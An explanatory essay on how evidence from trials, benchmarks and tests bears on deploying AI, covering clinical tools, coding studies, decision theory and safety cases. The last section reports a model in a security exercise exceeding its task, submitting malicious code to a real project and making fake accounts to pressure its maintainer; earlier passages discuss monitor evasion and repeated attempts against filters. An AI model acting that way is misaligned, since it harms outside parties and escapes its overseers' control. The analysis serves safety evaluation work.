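*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Early tests of the new version produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that replies were arriving too late to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

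From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Clinicians had received training but no further encouragement, and they left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom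 the program recorded alerts but didn't display them. Engineers were also improving the tool during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

OpenAI funded the study and several of its employees are among the authors, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat it. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Because these raters didn't know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

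### Following the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They analysed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

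Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Judging by this trial, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. If the tool did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

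Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses that had set off red alerts, and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 195 completely, followed 573 in part and ignored 232. In 716 cases the panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. The clinicians seem to have made too little use of good advice, though people often worry that clinicians will trust a model too much.

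The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so in that respect it resembled the first month of Penda's rollout more than the later weeks, when the tool's effect was larger. The rollout had also ended only four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of those clinicians then joined the trial's control group, their better habits would have made the tool look less useful.

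The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the total cost of owning such a system may change this comparison.

### Reading the notes or examining the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then received a model's comments and could revise the plans. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, then rated both versions of each plan without being told which was which. The model's advice did not affect anyone's treatment.

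The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. Doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a necessary medicine but included more tests that the doctors thought useless.

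Academic doctors who only read the notes were much more favourable. They reviewed 59 cases, which Abaluck and colleagues had picked because the clinic's doctor had seen serious harm in the original plan or a marked change in the revised one. The academics found errors in about 48% of the revised plans and 63% of the originals. The clinic's doctors saw no clear improvement in the same 59 cases. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model had suggested more treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have known that the patients wouldn't keep up the treatment.

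Laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, were mixed. After the model's comments, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, but only one of each was positive.

| Study | Reviewers who read the notes | Evidence closer to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan rollout | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | 3.8% of patients who answered a follow-up call weren't feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool, a difference that chance could explain |
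| Kenyan trial | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| Nigerian study | Errors in 48% of plans instead of 63%, in 59 selected cases | Errors in 63% of plans instead of 64%, according to doctors who had examined the patients |

In all three studies the tool looks better to people who read the notes. This may be because real benefits to patients are small and hard to detect, or because a model that reads notes mostly improves notes. If the clinician never wrote down a rash, neither the model nor a reviewer with only the same notes can mention it. The Kenyan results fit both explanations, but the Nigerian results favour the second, because the clinic's doctors were rating the plans themselves and most of the plans had errors to fix.

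Missing information explained only part of the problem in Nigeria. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice improved a little, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

In both studies, the advice was weakest on tests. In Kenya, reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, 54% of those that ended with a yellow one and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For alerts about which tests to order, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so the colour didn't indicate how likely an error was. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions about laboratory tests were more likely to move a plan away from the doctor's (53%) than towards it (40%), while its general advice for patients was more likely to move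 the plan towards the doctor's. A clinic could reasonably keep such a tool for treatment and patient advice and switch off its comments on tests.

### Scans and screening

Older, single-purpose systems have both failed and succeeded in use. Many American hospitals used a program from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the program would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't between 76% and 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the figure was 63% at a Michigan hospital, compared with 50% for guessing. The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

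In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' retinas for a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reported that the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good pictures. A later study had a better result, although the case is famous as a failure. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 7,000 Thai patients at nine sites. The system was correct for 94.7% of them, a slightly higher share than the retina specialists who checked its work.

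AI also succeeded in breast screening in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program scored each scan, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in this group and did 44% fewer readings.

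In both successful cases, the system's task closely resembled the one it was tested on. It analyzed one kind of image, and the clinic had already decided what to do with each result. But in the Oxford trial, members of the public had to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply.

### Programmers on their own projects

The evidence on software development has changed quickly as models have improved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI for a task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or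 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The best models of the time could solve between 40% and 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. An earlier experiment had found that programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but they were building a basic web server, and the model had probably seen many examples of that task in training. The developers in METR's trial were hard to speed up because they were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code and knew the code very well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

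METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

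Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change an experiment's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment will show no benefit from AI. If the developer includes it, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. One participant described avoiding tasks of this kind.

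A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also estimated a speed-up, of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently tell to some extent which tasks suit AI, even though the earlier group badly misjudged the average effect.

### Code that passes the tests

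SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model's change to the code works, but in a real project, maintainers decide whether to merge the change, which means adding it to the official version. In March, METR (2026) reported on a review of 296 changes written by AI, carried out by four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written the changes, and it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections must have been a matter of taste or chance. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests weren't fit to merge.

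Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They accepted few more from Claude 4 Opus, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus's changes fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality. The benchmark scores therefore correctly showed that the models were improving, but overstated how often their work was ready to use.

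METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. A company whose staff send comments back to the agent may get much better results, but the staff's time adds to the cost.

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a later benchmark, FrontierCode, for which more than 20 maintainers turned their standards for merging into scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 51% on the full set of 150 tasks, and scores were much lower on the hardest ones. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's, because the tasks are different, but they suggest that in June 2026 code that passed tests still often fell short of maintainers' standards for merging.

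None of these studies covers the models programmers were using by the end of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. METR believed that AI was probably already speeding developers up at the start of that year. Stripe's report of a migration done in a day instead of two months suggests that the time saved on suitable work can be far larger than anything in METR's experiments. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor reason to keep coding agents out of a company today. It is still worth measuring time and quality on the company's own work, because both the benchmarks and the developers' impressions had wrongly suggested a speedup in early 2025.

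### Legal research and attitude questionnaires

Legal-research tools that suppliers had advertised as free of hallucinations gave false or unsupported answers to more than 17% of queries, according to figures Reynolds cites from Magesh and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The worst product hallucinated about a third of the time.

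GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated in about 43% of its answers, more than any of the products. The suppliers were therefore right that drawing on trusted documents reduces errors, but they were wrong to infer from the design that there would be none. Retrieval can find a real case that is irrelevant to the question, and the model can misread a relevant one. The products have changed since then, so a law firm should treat the 17% figure as a reason to test a tool, not as its current error rate.

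Test results can also mislead a buyer about how a model tends to behave. Jung and colleagues found reversed rankings for sexism and racism, so choosing the model with the lowest questionnaire score could be worse than choosing at random. An employer that wants to screen job applications with a model would learn more by changing the name on otherwise identical applications and comparing the results.

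### How well people judge the help they get

People who use a system every day learn things about it that benchmarks don't measure, but they often misjudge how much it helps. In the Nigerian study, health workers received nearly four suggestions per patient. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would bring a plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would take it further away. They were selective, but their choices were only slightly better than chance. Managers who rely on users to reject bad advice should measure how much of it they reject.

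A memorable success can also distort judgement. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, found signs of a heart defect in an infant and said she would have missed them without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The tool may have made an enormous difference to that family, and such a rare success could easily be lost in a trial's average. But we can't tell from this story how often the tool helps clinicians or misleads them.

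In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. They showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked whether they expected it to answer another correctly. From about 19,000 of these judgements, they worked out which questions people would entrust to a model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on those questions than less capable ones. A good answer to a hard question makes people confident that the model can answer easier ones, but a language model may still get those wrong. A weaker model fails early and visibly, so people don't rely on it.

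Surveys are subject to the same errors. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people who work with AI estimated how much it increased the value of their work. Their estimates were 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developers who had felt faster but worked more slowly. The upward trend is believable because it fits METR's other evidence, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

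### Which cases get studied

Published cases are a biased sample of deployments. Surprising failures attract researchers and journalists, while a tool that works as expected may never be written about. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 deployments succeed and 20 fail. If people write up half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, a reader will find 10 failures and 8 successes, and may conclude that most deployments fail. Suppliers, however, have an incentive to publicize successes, and they know of customer results that nobody else will see.

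Organisations also tend to deploy only systems that did well on tests. Researchers then compare how systems with similarly high scores perform in use, and may conclude that scores don't matter. Systems that scored badly might have performed far worse, but few hospitals would agree to use them.

Trial sites aren't typical either. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less for AI Consult to improve but probably also made it easier to introduce the tool well. A clinic with weaker staff and no audits could therefore gain either more or less from the tool.

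Trials are also slow. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and its results appeared a year later, when much better models were available. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark", meaning a record of how one version performed at one time.

### Which premise was at fault

The table sorts the cases by the premises that lie between "it can do this" and "we may use it here".

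| Premise | Where it failed or was in doubt | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| The thing tested is the thing deployed | Legal research tools, whose suppliers argued from the design without measuring errors in the finished product | The Kenyan trial, which tested the working tool inside the patient record |
| Cases and conditions match the test | Epic's sepsis program; the first Thai clinics; questionnaires about sexism and racism | The later Thai screening study |
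| People use the system as intended | The Oxford trial; unresolved alerts in Kenya; health workers in Nigeria who couldn't pick out the good advice | Kenya after coaching; breast screening in Sweden |
| Doing the task achieves the goal | Code that passed the tests but wasn't fit to merge; better clinical notes without a clear benefit to patients | Breast screening, where the program's scores helped radiologists find more cancers |
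| Errors and costs are acceptable compared with the alternatives | Experienced developers in early 2025, who worked faster without AI | Breast screening, which needed far fewer readings |

Some cases involve more than one premise. In Nigeria, for instance, nearly half of the model's suggestions didn't bring the plan closer to the doctor's, and the health workers failed to filter those out. If they had filtered perfectly, the plans would have improved even with the same model.

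Better models will remove some of these failures sooner than others. A model that writes cleaner code or reads court decisions more accurately will make fewer of the errors that METR's maintainers and Magesh and colleagues counted. But a better model can't darken a room in a Thai clinic or make a clinician read an alert. In the Oxford case, a chatbot could learn to ask about the symptoms that people leave out, but it would still depend on them to answer accurately and act on its advice.

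## When the evidence settles the decision, for or against deployment

When an office has tested a system well, the results sometimes leave only one sensible decision. More often they rule out some options and leave others open. The office should know which has happened before it pays for more tests.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose an exact way to tell whether the evidence settles the decision. They group every candidate that someone might consider with the others that have the same test evidence, and call each group a fibre. The evidence settles what to do with the candidates in a fibre exactly when they all call for the same action. If they call for different actions, the fibre is mixed, and nobody can tell from the evidence which kind of candidate they have.

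In symbols, let E(s) be the evidence recorded about a candidate s, and D(s) the action that s calls for. The evidence settles the action exactly when some rule φ gives the right action from the evidence alone:

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every s, or D = φ∘E

If such a rule exists, it gives the same answer for any two candidates with the same evidence, so no group is mixed. Conversely, if no group is mixed, the rule is to find a candidate's group and take the action that is right for all its members.

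### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the benefits office tries two translation systems on 1,000 of its letters and will accept at most five wrong deadlines.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of all kinds | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong deadlines | 1 | 20 |
| Action it calls for | Use | Reject |

If the office records only the total, it has the same evidence about both systems, 100 mistakes each. No rule based on that total alone can lead the office to use one system and reject the other.

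More statistics won't help if they come from the same total. The office could convert 100 mistakes into an accuracy of 90%, a rank among competitors or a confidence interval, but A and B would still get the same result. In general, a statistic T is a function of the evidence, T = h(E). If T were enough to determine the action, then E would be too, since anyone who has E can work out T. Testing another 1,000 letters and again recording only the total would probably bring each system to about 200 mistakes, which wouldn't help the office decide.

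The office needs more information. If it kept the translations, it can count the wrong deadlines, which the score left out. A well-founded assumption can also help. If the office knows that a separate program inserts every date and the model never changes them, it can approve either system under this rule without counting. In one of Mansouri and Arai's simulations, adding a valid assumption about an unmeasured quantity raised the share of cases they could decide from 16.1% to 97.0%, with no wrong decisions.

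Sometimes the total number of mistakes is enough to decide. A system that makes five mistakes or fewer can't have got more than five deadlines wrong, so the office can accept it. If the total is above five, the office can't decide from it alone, because the mistakes might all be wrong deadlines or all be misplaced commas.

The office also cares about letters it hasn't sent yet, so it has to allow for chance. One wrong deadline in 1,000 letters gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.47%, just under the 0.5% limit. Two would give 0.63%, so the office would need to check more letters to decide.

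Taken literally, the test can be passed by collecting so much detail that no two candidates match. Every group then has one member, so none can be mixed, but the office learns nothing about a new system that matches none of the old ones. When Mansouri and Arai applied the idea to new cases, they therefore relied on a group only if it had enough known members. In one dataset they required at least 50, all calling for the same action. Even with 50 out of 50, the group's exception rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

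### What happened with chemicals and materials

Mansouri and Arai tested their approach mainly on chemistry and materials science data, plus a small check on image classifiers. They didn't test it on language models.

Mansouri and Arai's most striking result uses JARVIS, a public collection of data and predictions about materials. The benchmark scores models on how well they predict a material's formation energy, which is the energy change when the material forms from its elements. But the decision depended on whether the material's band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity, was above a certain threshold. When they decided from the predicted formation energy alone, they got 20.3% of decisions wrong, averaged over 15 public models. They then decided from the prediction only when all the known materials with similar predictions fell on the same side of the threshold, and looked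 up the band gap of every other material. This cut wrong decisions to 0.128%.

That is a large improvement, but nearly all of it comes from measuring band gap, the property that matters. The benchmark settled only 2.46% of cases, and about one in twenty of those decisions was wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence for trusting benchmarks selectively, and much stronger evidence that formation energy is a poor guide to band gap.

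In the same exercise, looking up the band gaps was worthwhile if each measurement cost less than 20.7% of what a wrong decision cost. If approving the wrong material wasted $1,000, the laboratory should have been willing to pay up to $207 per measurement.

In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, grouping compounds by their results on seven tests left 97.9% of groups mixed, meaning that they contained compounds with different results on an eighth. Going with the majority in each group still gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds. Measuring the doubtful compounds reduced this to 0.027%, but was worthwhile only if a measurement cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. A mixed group shows that a mistake is possible, but the mistake may be rare and do little harm. Mansouri and Arai therefore also give a looser version of their test, in which evidence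 is good enough if some action is never worse than the best one by more than a chosen amount.

In all 50 random splits of the JARVIS data, the model that predicted formation energy most accurately was different from the one that best supported decisions about band gaps.

### Four ways to use one system

Somebody has to specify the action D before anyone can check whether the evidence determines it, and D depends on things that testing can't supply, such as how many wrong deadlines the office will tolerate. If it tolerated 25 instead of five, it could accept both A and B. It also has to decide how much worse a wrong deadline is than a clumsy sentence, and what it will do if it rejects the system.

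One way to combine these judgements is to compare expected losses. For each option, the office multiplies the cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, along with the cost of any checking. The following figures are invented:

- Of 1,000 letters a month, 300 set a deadline and 700 only give information.
- Missing a deadline costs a claimant $500. One in five people who get a deadline letter in English misses the deadline, and so does everyone whose translation contains a serious mistake.
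- An information letter in English costs the reader $10 in trouble on average. A translated one with a serious mistake costs $20.
- The system makes serious mistakes in 2% of Spanish letters and 30% of Armenian ones.
- A clerk's check costs $3 a letter and catches nine Spanish mistakes in ten. No clerk reads Armenian.

The table gives the monthly loss if all 1,000 letters are for readers of one language.

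| Option | Spanish | Armenian |
|---|---|---|
| No system: every letter goes out in English | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| Limited use: the system translates only information letters, unchecked | $30,280 | $34,200 |
| Supervised use: a clerk checks every translation | $3,328 | Not possible |
| Supervised use: a clerk checks only deadline letters | $1,480 | Not possible |
| Free use: the system translates everything, unchecked | $3,280 | $49,200 |

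For Spanish, the best option is to check only the deadline letters. Checking everything costs slightly more than checking nothing, because the office would spend $2,100 checking information letters to prevent only $252 of harm. For Armenian, limited use is best, and free use is worse than having no system. Translating a letter is better than leaving it in English only if the system's rate of serious mistakes is below 20% for deadline letters or 50% for information letters.

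The ranking depends on whose losses count. The office pays for the clerk, while claimants are harmed by missed deadlines, so an office that looked only at its own budget would choose free use in both languages. The method also treats breaching any duty as a loss that savings can offset. It therefore can't represent a rule like the federal requirement for a qualified reviewer, which excludes free use for critical health letters whatever the totals. The method can rank only the options somebody thought of, and paying a translator to do the office's standard templates once might be better than every option in the table.

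### How sure is sure enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

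The point has a simple numerical form. Let c be the loss from using a bad system and b the loss from rejecting a good one. To minimise expected loss, the office should use the system only if the probability that it is good is at least:

c / (c + b)

If using a bad system and rejecting a good one are equally bad mistakes, as they might be with a translator for party invitations, the office needs to be more than 50% confident that the system is good before using it. If using a bad system is nine times worse than rejecting a good one, the office needs to be 90% confident, and if it is 99 times worse, 99%.

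Higher stakes call for larger tests. If a system makes no mistakes with deadlines in testing, the office needs 460 letters to rule out an error rate above 0.5% with 90% confidence, and 919 letters for 99% confidence. But when people are losing benefits because they can't read their letters, insisting on 99% confidence prolongs that harm.

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known objection in 1956. He held that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let the people who must act apply their own values. On this view, the tester should tell the office that the upper bound on the rate of wrong deadlines is 0.47% and let the manager decide whether that is good enough.

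Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas strengthened the case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing to decisions that scientists make before they calculate anything. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, experts disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. An expert who is more worried about missing a poison has a reason to count the doubtful slides as showing tumours.

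The benefits office's scorers face the same difficulty if a translation changes "by March 5" to "before March 5". A claimant who replies on the 4th is safe, and one who replies on the 5th may be confused but isn't late. If a system makes four clear mistakes with deadlines and three of this kind, it passes if the scorers count only the four and fails if they count all seven. The tester can partly meet Jeffrey's ideal by reporting both counts. That is harder when the tester must judge how long to search for a dangerous ability, because a tester who stops after a week can't report what a second week would have revealed.

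### Capability as a reason to withhold

A model that translates only three letters in ten correctly is useless to the benefits office, which has to rely on every letter it sends. But a model that completes three cyberattacks in ten may be very useful to a criminal, who can discard the failures. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

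Generic capability, meaning success under some suitable conditions, matters more in a decision to withhold a model than in a decision to use one, because an attacker will look for those conditions, while a buyer may not know how to create them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts could still do serious harm, so a low success rate in one ordinary setting is weak evidence of safety.

The conditions have to be reachable. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can vary their prompts and tools but can't retrain the model. Once the company publishes the parameters, outsiders can retrain it too. Publishing the parameters therefore changes which conditions count and how many people can try them.

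One success at a harmful task is a reason to withhold a model only if the harm would be serious and the model adds to what people can already do. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a gap of that size persists, withholding a closed model may delay attackers by only a few months. That delay could still be very valuable if defenders use it to repair their software.

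### Arguing that a model can't

Developers and regulators increasingly set out such reasoning in a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. One type of safety case for AI is an argument from inability, which aims to show that the model can't do the dangerous thing. It typically goes like this:

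1. Describe how the model could cause the harm.
2. Identify tasks that the model would have to be able to do along the way.
3. Test it on those tasks, or on easier substitutes, while trying hard to get its best performance.
4. If it fails, conclude that it can't cause the harm in that way.

Easier substitute tasks strengthen the argument, because a model that can't break into an undefended practice network is unlikely to break into a defended one. The third step is the weak point because, while a success shows that the model can do the task, a failure may only show that the testers didn't find the right conditions.

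OpenAI's safety framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. It calls for tests with the best available scaffolds and, where necessary, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses (Samadi, 2026, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*). AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A model tested under a tight computing limit could therefore appear incapable when it had only run out of resources.

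Tests can also be too easy to establish a limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't use the tasks to put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the other evidence suggested an advance roughly in line with the trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it supports an inability argument much less strongly than consistent failure on a set of tasks would.

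Lee and colleagues point out that an AI safety case can also expire. A traditional safety case largely stays valid until the design changes, but after an AI model is released, people keep discovering things it can do. An argument that a model can't do something therefore needs a date and a list of what the testers tried.

### Arguing that safeguards will stop it

If a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer can argue instead that safeguards will prevent people from using that ability. Because filters can mask an ability without removing it, Samadi wants developers to publish results from before and after they apply safeguards, so that readers can see how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

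The share of attacks a filter stops isn't enough to judge it by. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, independently of one another, someone who can try 500 times will almost certainly get one through. If the company closes an account after three blocked attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 3%, and the safety of the system depends largely on how hard it is to open new accounts. The company has to test the whole system, preferably against people who change their approach when an attack fails. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report that found testing with a fixed set of attacks can produce false confidence.

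Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how a developer can move from one argument to another. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organisations were to use the model to secure software under Project Glasswing. An outside test by AISI supported the concern. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and describes the model as a step up over earlier ones.

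In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It couldn't claim that the model lacked the ability it had worried about two months earlier, so it added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5's counterpart, Mythos 5, remained available by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

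Like the benefits office, Anthropic had several options. It could have kept the model to itself, given it to selected defenders, released it with safeguards or released it without them. Keeping it back would have denied ordinary programmers a better tool and defenders a way of finding flaws, while releasing it without safeguards would have helped attackers find flaws too. Restricting the model in April and releasing a similar one with safeguards in June is a sensible response to those drawbacks, provided the safeguards work, but the restriction alone is no evidence that they do.

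### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The model's inability to cause harm and its safeguards are the main considerations when the danger is a person misusing it. When the danger is that an agent will do something harmful that nobody asked for, what the model tends to do also matters, because it might be able to delete a company's records yet never do so unless instructed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three kinds of argument in its section on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend.

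| Kind of argument | A claim in Anthropic's report | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A test in which a model carries out a long task without its monitors noticing |
| Propensity | Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that shows up everywhere, is very unlikely | Harmful conduct in settings that earlier tests didn't cover |
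| Safeguards | Catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to be mitigated | Harmful conduct that the monitoring misses |

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and training, and didn't think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

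The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. METR's agreement therefore carries limited weight, and it may not last. The argument that the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough gets weaker with each more capable model. The conclusion would then have to rest more on the other two arguments, which METR found less convincing.

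A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it is poor. Anthropic argued in February that the risk of its models automating research and development with catastrophic results was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, but didn't say that the risk was high. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it goes off before the danger is high. By Rudner's reasoning, the worse it would be to miss the danger, the more false alarms are worth tolerating.

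### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

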